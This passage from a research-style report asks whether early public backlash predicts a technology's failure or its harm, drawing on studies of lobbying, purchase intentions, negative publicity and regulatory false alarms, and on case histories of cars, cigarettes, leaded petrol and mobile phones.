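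A better method is to collect all the coverage of a technology, or a random sample of it, and count how much is hostile. Dubèl and colleagues did this for ChatGPT in the Netherlands. To learn whether hostility predicts anything, researchers would have to do the same for products that failed.

### The "War of the Worlds" broadcast

Some famous panics were also much smaller than their reputation suggests. On 30 October 1938, CBS broadcast Orson Welles's play about a Martian invasion, partly in the form of news bulletins. Pooley and Socolow call the panic it caused "so tiny as to be practically immeasurable", as quoted in Poynter's *Threatened by radio, newspapers exaggerated 'War of the Worlds' panic*.

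Their main evidence is that the audience was small. A telephone survey by the ratings firm C. E. Hooper put it at about 2 per cent of households, and a survey that CBS commissioned the next day also found few listeners. The Daily Beast's *The 'War of the Worlds' Panic Is a Myth* puts the audience at under 4 per cent and notes that Welles was competing with a very popular ventriloquist on NBC.

A few journalists checked for panic at the time. According to the Star Tribune's *'War of the Worlds'*, reporters at the *Long Island Daily Press* telephoned 50 people on the night of the broadcast. Four were listening to the play, and none of them was upset. Newspapers in Chicago and Salt Lake City reported no local panic. The media scholar W. Joseph Campbell, quoted by Snopes, called most of the coverage elsewhere "almost entirely anecdotal".

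Most of the evidence on the other side comes from Hadley Cantril, a public opinion researcher at Princeton. His book *The Invasion from Mars* (1940) became a founding work of audience research, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *From Mercury to Mars* (2013). Cantril estimated that 6 million people heard the play, 1.7 million of them believed it was news, and 1.2 million were frightened or disturbed.

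He relied heavily on a poll taken about six weeks later. By then the broadcast was famous, and some people probably remembered hearing a programme they had only read about. His team also interviewed 135 people in depth, but chose more than 100 of them because the play had upset them. Those interviews can explain why some listeners believed in the Martians, but not how many did. Even 1.2 million people would have been only about 1 per cent of the population.

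Socolow acknowledged in an interview with WNYC Studios that nobody has accurate numbers, and the Hooper survey measured listening, not fear. But even if the panic had been real, the episode would be poor evidence about the spread of radio, because listeners feared an invasion rather than their radios, and most American homes already had a radio by 1938.

### When incumbents lobby

The largest systematic study of opposition and adoption, *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2006), examines whether organised producers of an old technology slow its replacement by persuading governments to obstruct it. It does not cover public alarm. The data come from 23 rich countries between 1788 and 2001 and cover 20 technologies, including steelmaking processes, telephones, cars, ships and industrial robots.

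Lobbying is hard to observe, so they worked out where it should succeed. In their model, a business chooses between the old equipment and the new. Both cost $\bar a$ per unit at first, and heavy regulation adds $\tau$ to the cost of the new one. The business will choose the new technology in spite of the regulation if

$$d\left(\frac{\bar a}{\bar a+\tau}\right)^{\alpha} \geq 1$$

where $d$ is how many times more output the new equipment yields and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly output grows as the business uses more equipment. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5 and the regulation doubles the cost. The new technology then has to be at least 1.41 times as productive. A technology twice as good as the old one spreads anyway, but one that is 20 per cent better has to wait.

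The old producers also need enough profit to pay for the regulation, and legislators have to be willing to sell it. Legislators can be expected to demand a higher price where voters can remove them or courts can convict them. Comin and Hobijn therefore predicted that military rule, weak courts and a lack of democracy would slow new technologies that competed closely with an older one, and would matter less for other technologies.

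The data were consistent with this. After allowing for income, schooling and electricity production, they found that each political condition they measured had a significantly larger effect on technologies with a close predecessor. They estimate that lobbying accounts for about half of the variation in how far those technologies had spread, once differences between technologies and periods are removed. The abstract of the published version, Comin and Hobijn (2009), keeps the conclusion that lobbies are an important barrier.

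In late nineteenth-century China, for example, owners of river junks and officials who profited from shipping the rice tribute by canal fought the railways. Opponents blew up bridges, and the authorities refused permits or forced builders to use domestic parts. By 1899 China had 829 kilometres of track. Spain, about a nineteenth of China's size, had 13 times as much. Its rivers were not navigable, so it had almost no canal interests to oppose railways.

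In another example, Japan had caught up with France in telephones per person by the early 1930s. Under the military government that followed, Japanese manufacturers won limits on foreign investment, and Japan fell behind France again until 1960. This case is less convincing because World War II also destroyed much of urban Japan in those years.

Comin and Hobijn infer the lobbying from its expected effects rather than measuring it. They also had to judge which technologies had close rivals, and some of their judgements are debatable. For example, they counted mobile phones as having a close rival because, by one estimate, they were only a third more productive than landlines. Some of the results weaken or disappear when the analysis uses only changes within countries over time.

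More importantly, all 20 technologies eventually succeeded, and in the model the new technology always wins in the end. The study is therefore good evidence that incumbents can delay a technology, which fits the long fight over margarine, but it can't show how often they stop one entirely. It also leaves out public opinion. In related work on why countries adopt technologies at different speeds, Comin and Hobijn found that education, type of government, openness to trade and the adoption of earlier technologies mattered most.

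### What people say they will buy

People's stated intentions to buy a product predict its sales, but imperfectly, according to *Consumers' Purchase Intentions and their Behavior* (Morwitz, 2012), a review of 60 years of research. A poll in which most people reject a product is therefore an imperfect forecast of failure. Companies do use polls as forecasts. In one study cited in the review, between 70 and 90 per cent of market research clients said they regularly measured purchase intentions.

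People who plan to buy a product often don't, because they lose their job or the product disappoints. People who say they won't buy it change their minds less often, which seems to be a reason to take a hostile poll seriously. But they are also the larger group in such a poll, so they can still make up most of the buyers. Suppose that 10 per cent of people intend to buy a product and half of them do, while a tenth of the other 90 per cent change their minds. The first group supplies buyers equal to 5 per cent of the population, and the second supplies 9 per cent.

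*When Do Purchase Intentions Predict Sales?* (Morwitz, Steckel and Gupta, 1997; published 2007) combined data from many earlier studies. Purchase intentions predicted purchases better for existing products than for new ones, and better for durable goods, over short periods, and when the survey question named a specific brand or model.

The 2013 polls about Google Glass met some of these conditions, since Glass was a durable good and the questions named it. But it was a new kind of product that hardly anyone had tried, and most of the questions set no time limit. The polls could give some indication of Glass sales over the next year, but they were a poor guide to whether people would buy camera glasses ten years later.

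Enthusiasm for new products is also an unreliable predictor of adoption. In three field studies, Alexander (2008) compared "really new" products with improved versions of familiar ones. People formed fewer long-term plans to buy the really new products and carried out those plans less often, and the difference grew with time. This may help explain why a product that interested more than 70 per cent of Pollfish's respondents sold so badly.

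Purchase intentions are more useful for established products. *Sales Forecasts for Existing Consumer Products and Services* (Armstrong, Morwitz and Kumar, 2000) found that combining several intentions-based forecasts gave errors about a third lower than extrapolating past sales. Forecasters have no past sales to compare with when a technology is new, which is when early opposition is of most interest.

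### When bad publicity sells

Opposition also makes a product better known. To measure this effect, Berger, Sorensen and Rasmussen tracked weekly American sales of 244 hardback novels that the *New York Times* reviewed between 2001 and 2003 (*Positive Effects of Negative Publicity*, 2010). They classed a review as negative if fewer than half of its opinionated sentences were favourable, and measured how sales changed immediately after each review.

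| Author's earlier books | Effect of a positive review | Effect of a negative review |
|---|---|---|
| None or one | About +41% | About +45% |
| Two to nine | About +32% | About +15%, not distinguishable from zero |
| Ten or more | About +52% | About −15% |

Bad reviews raised sales for little-known authors about as much as favourable ones did. Sales of one such author's novel, *Fierce People*, more than quadrupled after a reviewer complained that its characters had no personalities.

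The estimates for new and established authors are both imprecise. Given the standard errors, a bad review's true effect on a new author's sales could be anything from roughly no change to a doubling. The estimate for established authors is based on only 23 books, and the true effect could also be zero.

Two experiments support the proposed explanation that people remember the name of an unfamiliar product but forget what the critic thought of it. In one, 252 people read a good or bad review, supposedly about either a new John Grisham thriller or an invented book called *The Report*. A bad review lowered the ratings of both books when people rated them immediately. After distracting tasks, a bad review still lowered ratings of the Grisham book but no longer affected those of *The Report*. In the other experiment, with 137 people, a bad review made the invented book slightly more attractive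 than no review.

A bad review is a mild form of opposition, however, because it criticises a book without making people hostile to its readers. Book bans are closer to a moral panic. Uttara Ananthakrishnan and colleagues found in a 2025 study that American library lending of banned titles rose by about 12 per cent compared with similar books. But borrowing a book is free and private, unlike wearing a camera on your face, so even this comparison is limited.

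The standard model of how new products spread shows how publicity and embarrassment could pull in different directions. Frank Bass, an American marketing scholar, proposed it in 1969, and Goodwin and colleagues call it the best-known basic model in the field:

$$\frac{dY}{dt} = \left(p + q\,\frac{Y}{m}\right)(m - Y)$$

Here $Y$ is the number of people who have adopted so far and $m$ is the number who eventually will. The coefficient $p$ measures the influence of outside information, such as advertising and news, and $q$ measures the influence of people who already have the product. With typical values from past products, $p = 0.03$ and $q = 0.38$ a year, about 33 per cent of eventual users have adopted after five years and 81 per cent after ten.

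Now suppose a backlash doubles $p$, because everyone has heard of the product, and halves $q$, because owners are embarrassed to show it to their friends. After five years, adoption is 37 per cent, slightly higher than without the backlash, but after ten years it is 73 per cent, which is lower. These effects are invented, but they show that the same backlash could seem to help a product at first and hold it back later. A ban would instead reduce $m$.

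### Scoring 24 technologies

None of these studies gives the likelihood ratio for public opposition. A rough count shows how one could calculate it, and how easily the calculation can go wrong. Eighteen of the 24 technologies below appeared earlier in this report. The other six are additions that met little opposition. Three of them succeeded (DVD players, digital cameras and flat-screen televisions) and three failed.

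The clearest of these failures is 3D television. Manufacturers began promoting it heavily in 2010, after the 3D film *Avatar* succeeded. Viewers had to wear special glasses and had little to watch. The last big makers dropped it in 2017. A few people warned about headaches, but there was nothing like a campaign against it. Two other failures were quadraphonic sound, which suffered from incompatible formats, and Amazon's Fire Phone, which lasted about a year after its launch in 2014.

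A technology counts as having spread if it became common in the relevant market and stayed common. A backlash counts as early opposition only if it was prominent before adoption rose steeply or, for a failure, before the product was withdrawn.

| | Spread | Did not spread, or did not last |
|---|---|---|
| **Early backlash** | Kodak camera, margarine, violent video games, generative AI **(4)** | GM food in Europe, supersonic airliners, Street View in Germany, Paris e-scooters, Facebook's face recognition, Google Glass **(6)** |
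| **Little early backlash** | Bicycle, telephone, radio, comic books, television, GM crops in the US, Ray-Ban Meta glasses, DVD players, digital cameras, flat-screen televisions **(10)** | Ray-Ban Stories, 3D television, quadraphonic sound, Fire Phone **(4)** |

Four of the 14 successes met an early backlash, and so did six of the ten failures:

$$LR = \frac{4/14}{6/10} \approx 0.48$$

Taken at face value, an early backlash halves the odds that a technology will spread. But several of the codings are doubtful. The warnings about bicycles appeared while sales were climbing, so one could call them early. More than 600 million people had opted in to Facebook's face recognition before Meta removed it, so one could say that it spread. Recoding those two cases moves the ratio halfway to 1:

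| Coding | Successes with a backlash | Failures with a backlash | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 of 14 | 6 of 10 | 0.48 |
| Bicycle met an early backlash | 5 of 14 | 6 of 10 | 0.60 |
| Facebook's face recognition also spread | 6 of 15 | 5 of 9 | 0.72 |
| Street View also spread, and Ray-Ban Meta glasses did not | 7 of 15 | 4 of 9 | 1.05 |
| Original, but a backlash at any time counts | 11 of 14 | 6 of 10 | 1.31 |

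The fourth row is defensible too. Google brought Street View back to Germany in 2023, and Meta's glasses, though they number in the millions, have reached only a tiny share of the population. With all four changes, a backlash is almost useless for predicting whether a technology will spread.

The last row shows how much timing matters. Including late critics of technologies such as radio, comics and television makes a backlash a sign of success rather than failure.

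The choice of cases matters even more than the coding. This sample is hand-picked, so it illustrates the method but doesn't give a true rate. Five of the six failures that met a backlash were included because they are known examples of opponents getting their way. Removing those five would raise the original ratio from 0.48 to 1.43. Keeping them but adding ten more forgotten gadgets that nobody opposed, which would not be hard to find, would raise it to 0.95.

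A proper test would start with a complete list, such as every new type of consumer device shown at the main trade fairs in one year. People who didn't know the outcomes would score the press coverage and official reactions from the first few months, and someone else would check which devices had spread after ten years. Most would probably have failed without attracting much attention, so the list would need to be long to include enough products that met opposition.

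### Which opposition to take seriously

Opponents' power to block sales probably matters more than how angry they are. In the five cases that critics are known for winning, they had a government, a regulator or a court that could close the market or make staying in it expensive. Of the other five technologies that met an early backlash, only Google Glass failed. This contrast is partly circular, because the first five were included as cases that critics won. But it fits Comin and Hobijn's finding that incumbents do the most damage where the state will act for them. The power also has to work in practice. Italy's regulator blocked ChatGPT, but many users were soon looking for ways around the block.

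Who is objecting also matters. A newspaper columnist risks little by predicting that a gadget will be a menace. But when incumbents run a costly campaign against a technology, as dairy farmers did against margarine, it can be a sign that customers will want the technology but may have to wait for it.

Users' complaints affect sales most directly, because users decide whether to keep using a product and whether to recommend it. Ray-Ban Stories caused no great scandal, but most owners stopped using them, which was a better warning about the product than the commentary on its camera. Bystanders aren't customers, but they affect sales when they can vote on a product, as in Paris, or when they can recognise a device and embarrass the person wearing it.

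The volume of hostile coverage is a poor guide to whether a technology will spread. It grows as the technology becomes popular, it includes stories that newspapers copied or exaggerated, and it can attract customers as well as put them off. People mocked "Kodak fiends" in the 1890s much as they mocked Google Glass wearers as "Glassholes" in 2013, but only the Kodak sold well.

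## Does early opposition predict harm?

Testing whether early warnings tend to be right requires comparing old warnings with later evidence. The main attempt to do this grew out of a dispute over the precautionary principle, the idea that governments may restrict a suspected danger before the evidence against it is complete. Opponents say the principle produces needless rules against imaginary risks. In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) looked for examples by searching the literature and interviewing experts from universities, industry and campaign groups. They compiled 88 cases that someone had described as needless regulation.

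### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Hansen and Tickner updated the study in 2013 for the European Environment Agency, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. They count a case as a "regulatory false positive" only if regulators acted against the suspected risk, for example with a ban or a warning label, and later evidence gave "high confidence" (a probability of at least 67 per cent) that the activity did not pose that risk. Only four of the 88 cases met both conditions.

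| Verdict | Cases | Reason for the verdict | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | The hazard existed and people or nature were exposed to it | Acid rain |
| Undecided | 32 | The evidence was uncertain or disputed | Mobile phones and cancer |
| Alarm without regulation | 11 | Regulators took no action | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Risk defined too narrowly | 7 | Those who called the alarm false had ignored other hazards | Nuclear power |
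| Trade-off between risks | 6 | Removing one risk would have increased another | Nitrites in bacon |
| False positive | 4 | Regulators acted, and the risk was not there | Saccharin |

In 1977 the United States required a warning label on saccharin, an artificial sweetener, because it had given rats bladder cancer. Scientists later found that it does so through a process that does not seem to matter in humans, and Congress dropped the label in 2000.

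Food irradiation uses radiation to kill bacteria and insects. American regulators withdrew permission for irradiated canned bacon in 1968, after animals that ate irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. They approved nothing more until the 1980s. In 1981 the World Health Organization reviewed the research and found irradiated food safe to eat.

The remaining two false positives concerned diseases, not consumer products. In January 1976 a flu virus resembling the 1918 pandemic virus infected soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people had received the vaccine by December, when officials stopped the programme because of a rare nerve disease that affected roughly one vaccinated person in 100,000 to 200,000. The expected epidemic never came. In 1970 southern corn leaf blight, a fungal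 disease, damaged the American maize crop, so the Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize the next year. The blight returned but did much less damage, probably because the weather had changed.

Hansen and Tickner think most of these decisions were reasonable at the time. A warning can be a false alarm without anyone having panicked. In 1977, for example, nobody could have known that rats were a special case.

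The first condition in their definition suits a study of regulators, but it excludes many false alarms. In 1998 the British doctor Andrew Wakefield and colleagues published a study of 12 children that suggested a link between autism and the MMR vaccine, which protects against measles, mumps and rubella. Large studies found no link. Because no government withdrew the vaccine, Hansen and Tickner do not count the case as a false positive, but it was a false alarm in the ordinary sense, and a harmful one. The share of English two-year-olds vaccinated fell from about 92 per cent to 80 per cent, and in 2012 and 2013 a measles outbreak around Swansea, in Wales, produced over 1,000 reported cases.

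### Cox's objection

The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox welcomed Hansen and colleagues' attempt to count false alarms but criticized their method. In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) argued that they had labelled many uncertain risks as real. He said they had treated statistical associations as proven causes and cautious regulatory assumptions as measurements. In one case, they had used an assumption that children swallowed contaminated soil as evidence that fears about dioxin, a toxic chemical, were justified. He wrote that such criteria could make even a non-existent risk look real, which might be why the search had found so few false alarms.

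Hansen and colleagues published a reply in the same issue of the journal. In the later chapter, Hansen and Tickner accept that sorting the cases is partly subjective and that other researchers might sort some differently. Because they examined so many cases, they remain confident that genuine false positives are rare.

This answers only part of the objection. If Cox is right about a particular case, it moves from "real" to "undecided", and the number of proven false alarms stays at four. But the two verdicts require very different standards of proof. A case counts as real if there was a hazard and some exposure to it, so a poison would qualify even in harmlessly small amounts. A case counts as false only if experts largely agree that there was no risk. The list classes monosodium glutamate, a flavouring that food regulators consider safe in normal amounts, as a real risk. It also errs in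 the other direction, classing mad cow disease and its human form as undecided, although by 2013 few scientists doubted that infected beef had killed more than 170 people in Britain.

Hansen and Tickner suggest that companies have deliberately spread stories of over-regulation, which would explain why so many of the 88 proved unfounded. They also suggest that false positives are rare because courts, cost–benefit tests and slow procedures stop regulators from acting on most weak warnings. If so, the rarity of needless rules is poor evidence of how often the people who raise alarms are right.

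### Why these collections give no success rate

Hansen and Tickner's 88 cases cannot be used to estimate how often early warnings are right, because a case could get onto the list only if someone had called it a false alarm. The list therefore leaves out warnings that everyone accepts and those that everyone has forgotten. Of the cases that Hansen and Tickner settled as real or false, 88 per cent were real. That share would fall to 65 per cent if all 11 unregulated alarms were also false, and to 37 per cent if every undecided case were false too.

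The European Environment Agency's other case studies have the opposite bias. For *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), specialists in particular hazards identified when the first warnings had appeared and how people had responded. All 14 cases were missed warnings. The editors had invited industry representatives to submit false alarms but received no suitable ones. The second volume (2013) added the chapter on false alarms but again consisted mostly of missed warnings, on topics chosen with the help of the editors and scientific advisers.

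People who look back from a disaster will usually find someone who predicted it. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 new products do serious harm, and that early critics warned about 40 of those 50 and 190 of the other 950. Anyone who studied only the disasters would find that 80 per cent of them had an early warning, but only 40 of the 230 warnings, or 17 per cent, would be right. A warning would still raise the chance of serious harm from 5 to 17 per cent, because harmful products would be four times as likely as the others to draw one (80 against 20 per cent, a likelihood ratio of 4).

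The American sociologist Allan Mazur came closer to measuring a success rate. He took 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971, which another researcher had collected in the 1970s, and judged them with about 30 more years of evidence. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book, reports that 18 of the warnings were valid and 13 were not. This is a better sample because the researcher who collected the cases could not have known the outcome of many of the disputes. But it covers only health scares that became national controversies, and it is small, so the true rate for alarms of this kind could easily be anywhere from about 40 to 75 per cent.

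Even Mazur's figure isn't enough to calculate a likelihood ratio for harm. That would also require a list of products that caused no alarm and a count of how many turned out to be dangerous.

### Cars

One objection to the car was that it would kill pedestrians. A British law of 1865, written for steam engines on the roads, limited them to two miles an hour in towns and required someone to walk ahead with a red flag. In August 1896, a car giving demonstration rides at London's Crystal Palace killed Bridget Driscoll, the first pedestrian in Britain to die that way, and the coroner reportedly hoped that it would never happen again. In 1923, 42,000 people in Cincinnati signed a petition for a local law requiring every car to have a device that limited it to 25 miles an hour. Car dealers campaigned against the proposal, and voters rejected it.

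Other people worried about what cars would do to society. Woodrow Wilson, then president of Princeton University, said in 1906 that nothing had done more to spread "socialistic feeling" than motorists, whom he saw as a picture of the arrogance of wealth. In the 1920s a juvenile court judge in Indiana called the car a house of prostitution on wheels.

The fear about pedestrians was right. Road crashes now kill about 1.2 million people a year worldwide, and more than half of them are pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists. Whether the danger has grown or shrunk depends on the measure:

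| United States | 1921 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Road deaths | About 13,000 | About 41,000 |
| Deaths per 100 million miles driven | 24 | 1.3 |
| Deaths per 100,000 people | 12 | 12 |

Driving a mile has become about 95 per cent less deadly, thanks to better roads, driving tests, traffic lights, seat belts and safer cars. Safety campaigners fought for several of these. But Americans drive so much more than they did in 1921 that crashes kill the same share of the population each year.

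Little of the resentment Wilson feared developed, because cars soon became cheap enough for workers to drive them too. The judge was right that cars gave young couples privacy, as bicycles had before them, though calling that a harm is a moral judgement. Hardly anyone foresaw the harm exhaust fumes would do, and many early supporters expected cars to make cities cleaner by ridding them of horse manure.

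### Cigarettes

In 1880 most American tobacco users chewed tobacco or smoked pipes and cigars. In 1881 James Bonsack patented a machine that could roll about 120,000 cigarettes a day, the output of 40 skilled workers rolling by hand. As the price fell, reformers came to see the cigarette as a vice that led boys to drink and crime. Lucy Page Gaston, who led the Anti-Cigarette League, spoke of "cigarette face", much as doctors had spoken of "bicycle face". Between 1893 and 1921 about 15 states banned the sale of cigarettes, and Kansas repealed the last of these bans in 1927.

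Opponents of cigarettes objected mainly on moral grounds, but they also cited health. Tennessee's supreme court upheld the state's cigarette ban in 1898 on the grounds that cigarettes were harmful to health and "inherently bad, and bad only". In 1914 Thomas Edison told the carmaker Henry Ford that burning cigarette paper gave off acrolein, which he said permanently damaged brain cells. Edison refused to employ cigarette smokers, but he smoked cigars and did not think they carried the same danger.

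Lung cancer was then so rare that few doctors had reason to connect it with smoking. The disease usually takes decades to develop, and Americans smoked only about 54 cigarettes per adult in 1900. By 1963 they smoked more than 4,300 per adult.

Decisive evidence against smoking began to appear in 1950, when the British researchers Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill reported on the smoking habits of hospital patients. Of 649 men with lung cancer, only two had never smoked, compared with 27 of 649 similar men with other illnesses. The cancer patients had also smoked more heavily. Doll and Hill could not say which substance in the smoke was responsible, and sceptics suggested that some inherited trait might cause both the habit and the disease. Later studies that followed healthy people over time showed the same pattern, and found that the risk fell when people gave up smoking. Smoking now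 kills about 480,000 Americans a year, including some 41,000 who die from other people's smoke.

The reformers of 1900 were right that cigarettes would do great harm but wrong about what the harm would be. This mistake might not have mattered much for a total ban, because an effective ban meant to protect people's characters would also have protected their lungs. It matters a great deal for any milder remedy. If manufacturers had taken Edison's advice and changed the paper, they would have prevented hardly any cancer, and smokers might have felt safer.

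The mistake also affects how much credit the critics deserve. Someone who predicts serious harm from every new pleasure will eventually be right about one. Gaston was right about cigarettes, but that is no reason to trust her judgement of the next product, whereas Doll and Hill had a method that would have worked on other products too.

### Leaded petrol

In December 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that adding a little tetraethyl lead to petrol stopped engines from "knocking", or burning their fuel unevenly. The new fuel went on sale in 1923. In October 1924 the additive poisoned workers at a New Jersey refinery, and five died, some after violent hallucinations. New York City and several other places banned leaded petrol.

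Doctors had known for centuries that lead was a poison, but it was unclear whether the small amount in exhaust fumes would hurt the public. Alice Hamilton, the leading American expert on industrial poisons, thought it would. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted in 1925 that the poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol, and many cars would need it, before the government noticed.

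A committee appointed by the US Surgeon General examined 252 drivers and garage workers and reported in 1926 that it had found no good reason to ban leaded gasoline. But it had looked for obvious poisoning in people exposed for no more than two or three years, and it recommended further studies as use increased. The government left most of that research to the industry, and Robert Kehoe, the medical adviser to the additive's manufacturer, dominated the subject for about 40 years.

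In 1979 the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman and colleagues published a study of children in two towns near Boston. They measured lead in the children's milk teeth, which store a record of past exposure. Those with the most lead scored about four points lower on intelligence tests than those with the least, even after the researchers allowed for family differences. By then the United States had begun to cut the lead in petrol, partly because lead ruined the catalytic converters that clean exhaust fumes. Average lead levels in Americans' blood fell by more than three quarters between the late 1970s and about 1990. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

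This fully qualifies as a missed warning, and Needleman co-wrote a chapter on it for the European Environment Agency. Hamilton and Henderson identified the poison, how people would take it in, and who was at risk. Henderson also described how the fuel would become hard to remove, 55 years before Collingridge made the same argument about technology in general. Neither could predict the size of the effect or its main form, a small loss of intelligence in millions of apparently healthy children, because nobody in 1925 had the means to measure it.

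A lack of early opposition doesn't show that a technology is safe either. Around 1930 Midgley and his colleagues developed his other famous invention, chlorofluorocarbons, as a safe replacement for the toxic gases then used in refrigerators. The new gases caused no comparable dispute because they didn't burn or poison anyone. In 1974 two chemists worked out that these gases could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light.

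### Mobile phones

In January 1993 David Reynard, a Florida man, said on the television show *Larry King Live* that a mobile phone had caused his wife's fatal brain tumour. Shares in Motorola, a leading manufacturer, fell sharply. A court later dismissed his lawsuit for lack of scientific evidence, but the fear persisted. According to slides published by CCCEP (2015), a British research centre, the European Environment Agency issued an early warning about phones and cancer in 2007.

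Phones send and receive radio waves, which, unlike X-rays, are too weak to break the chemical bonds in DNA. In 2011 the WHO's cancer agency nevertheless classified these waves as "possibly carcinogenic". *Trends in the incidence of brain cancer*, a Spanish study from 2025, notes that the agency relied mainly on one study that followed phone users over time and five that compared people with and without tumours. A known weakness of these comparisons is that people with a brain tumour may search their memories for a cause and overestimate how much they used a phone.

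In 2018 the WHO asked experts which possible health effects of radio waves mattered most, and it has since commissioned 12 systematic reviews, according to BfS's *Spotlight on "The effect of exposure to radiofrequency fields on cancer risk"* (2025). In the review of cancer in humans, *The effect of exposure to radiofrequency fields on cancer risk* (2024), Karipidis, Baaken and colleagues concluded with moderate certainty that mobile phones probably do not increase the risk of the main types of brain tumour in adults, or of brain tumours in children.

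Other evidence supports this. Pappas, in *RFK, Jr., is focusing attention on electromagnetic fields* (2026), describes a study that followed more than 250,000 people and found no link between phone use and brain cancer. *A review of potential health risks of radiofrequency electromagnetic field exposure* (2026) summarises a 14-country study that compared 899 people aged 10 to 24 who had brain tumours with 1,910 who did not. The heaviest phone users had, if anything, slightly fewer tumours. Phones are unlikely to protect the brain; some patients probably used theirs less once early symptoms appeared.

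Cancer registries can be used to check for harm without relying on anyone's memory. Nearly everybody now uses a mobile phone, so even a small increase in cancer risk should produce a visible number of extra cases. Australia's brain cancer rate has not risen in 20 years of growing mobile phone use.

The dispute isn't over. Frank, Moskowitz and colleagues argue in *The Systematic Review on RF-EMF Exposure and Cancer by Karipidis et al* that serious flaws in the review of human studies undermine its conclusions. Another critique, *The WHO-commissioned systematic reviews on health effects of radiofrequency radiation*, cites findings on male fertility and pregnancy and calls for lower exposure limits. *Effects of radiofrequency electromagnetic field exposure on cancer in laboratory animal studies* (2025), which the WHO partly funded, reports the result that is hardest to explain away. It found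 evidence of extra tumours in animals, most clearly in the brain and in the nerves of the heart. But nobody understands how radio waves would cause them, and it is unclear how to convert a rat's dose into a person's. In the largest of these experiments, researchers exposed rats' whole bodies for about nine hours a day for two years, and the exposed males lived longer than the unexposed ones.

Kundi and Hutter (2026), in *Interpretation of Epidemiological Studies*, suggest instead that phones might make existing brain tumours grow faster. These tumours take around 30 years to develop, so phones can hardly have started the ones that researchers have studied. Faster growth would bring some diagnoses forward, so registries should have recorded at least a temporary rise in diagnoses as phones spread.

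The cancer agency's advisers recommended in 2019 and again in 2024 that it reassess radio waves. *U.S. policy on wireless technologies and public health protection* (December 2025) reports that it had not yet set a date. In September 2026, Pappas reports, the US health department asked the public for stories of harm from phones and Wi-Fi, which will produce anecdotes like Reynard's but no comparison group. On present evidence, the claim that phones cause a noticeable amount of brain cancer looks like a false alarm. Hansen and Tickner reasonably called it undecided in 2013, because health agencies then had too little evidence on more than ten years of use to rule out a risk, but that reason is now much weaker.

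Phones do kill people by distracting drivers, a danger that attracted less fear. In 1969, before mobile phones were on sale, British psychologists had 24 men drive a test course while answering questions over a telephone link. The men became worse at judging whether the car would fit through a gap. In 1997 the Canadian researchers Donald Redelmeier and Robert Tibshirani studied 699 drivers who owned mobile phones and had been in a crash. They used billing records to compare each driver's calls just before the crash with calls at a similar time on an earlier day. The risk of a crash was about four times higher during a call, and hands-free phones were no safer.

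American police reports linked phones to crashes that killed about 410 people in 2021. The true number is probably higher, since surviving drivers have good reason not to admit they were using a phone. Many victims are bystanders, such as cyclists or people in other cars.

### Which warnings held up?

We might expect a warning to be more reliable if it specifies a mechanism, a measurable dose, and the people who will be harmed. These cases let us compare such warnings with vaguer ones about character or decline.

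| Warning | Mechanism | Measurable dose | Identifiable victims | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars will kill pedestrians | Yes | Yes: speed, traffic | Yes | Right |
| Cars corrupt the young | No | No | Vague | Too vague to settle |
| Cigarettes ruin boys' characters | No | Not at the time | Yes | No good evidence |
| Burning cigarette paper destroys brain cells | Yes | Not at the time | Yes | Wrong harm |
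| Smoking causes lung cancer | Not yet known | Yes: cigarettes a day | Yes | Right |
| Lead in exhaust fumes will poison the public | Yes | Partly: lead in air and blood | Yes | Right |
| Saccharin causes bladder cancer in people | Not yet known | Yes | Yes | False alarm |
| Phones cause brain cancer | None established | Yes: hours of calls | Yes | Probably a false alarm |
| Phones cause crashes | Yes | Yes: time on the phone | Yes | Right |

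The specific warnings were more accurate. Five of the seven that were not about character correctly predicted that the product would be dangerous, if Edison's counts, and four named the right danger. Neither warning about character has held up. Nine examples chosen with the outcomes already known can't prove a rule, but they suggest how each feature affects a warning's accuracy.

A measurable dose mainly makes a warning easy to check. Doll and Hill used it to confirm that heavier smokers got more cancer, and later researchers used it to find that heavier phone users did not. A judge's claim that cars corrupt the young can't be tested this way. Warnings about character may therefore look worse partly because nobody can confirm them.

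A warning that gives a mechanism is more reliable if people have already seen that mechanism cause harm. Everyone knew what happens when a heavy vehicle hits a pedestrian, and lead had just killed refinery workers. Edison's claim that acrolein damaged smokers' brains sounded equally scientific, but he had not shown any such damage. Requiring a mechanism would also have excluded the warning about lung cancer, the most important one in the table.

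Pointing to victims is the weakest of the three, because people raising almost any alarm can find some. Reynard's wife did die of a brain tumour, and the delinquents Fredric Wertham treated did read comics. Doll and Hill went further by comparing patients with similar people who did not have the disease. Warnings of covert filming needed no such comparison, because the recording is itself the harm.

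In Mazur's 31 controversies, warnings that reached the press from scientists doing ordinary research at established institutions were true more than twice as often as those from officials or campaigners. *Resources* also reports that a warning was more likely to be valid if it appeared when the news was not already full of other health scares. Hyped warnings were as likely to be true as ones that newspapers treated routinely, so hype has a likelihood ratio of about 1.

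These are only tendencies, as the campaign against the insecticide DDT shows. Mazur's clues would have counted against Rachel Carson, whose book *Silent Spring* made the danger famous in 1962. She was a writer with scientific training but no post at a research institution, and her readers had just lived through other scares. She was right that DDT was devastating wildlife, and researchers later found that it made birds' eggshells so thin that they broke in the nest. Her suggestion that it also causes cancer in people is still uncertain.

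## Was the alarm about social media and teenagers right?

Critics have warned about social media for about 20 years, and nearly every American teenager uses it anyway. In 2024 the Pew Research Center found that nine in ten used YouTube and about six in ten used TikTok and Instagram. Researchers still disagree about how much harm it does, partly because critics have warned of several different harms, from kidnapping to lost sleep, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

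### Predators on MySpace

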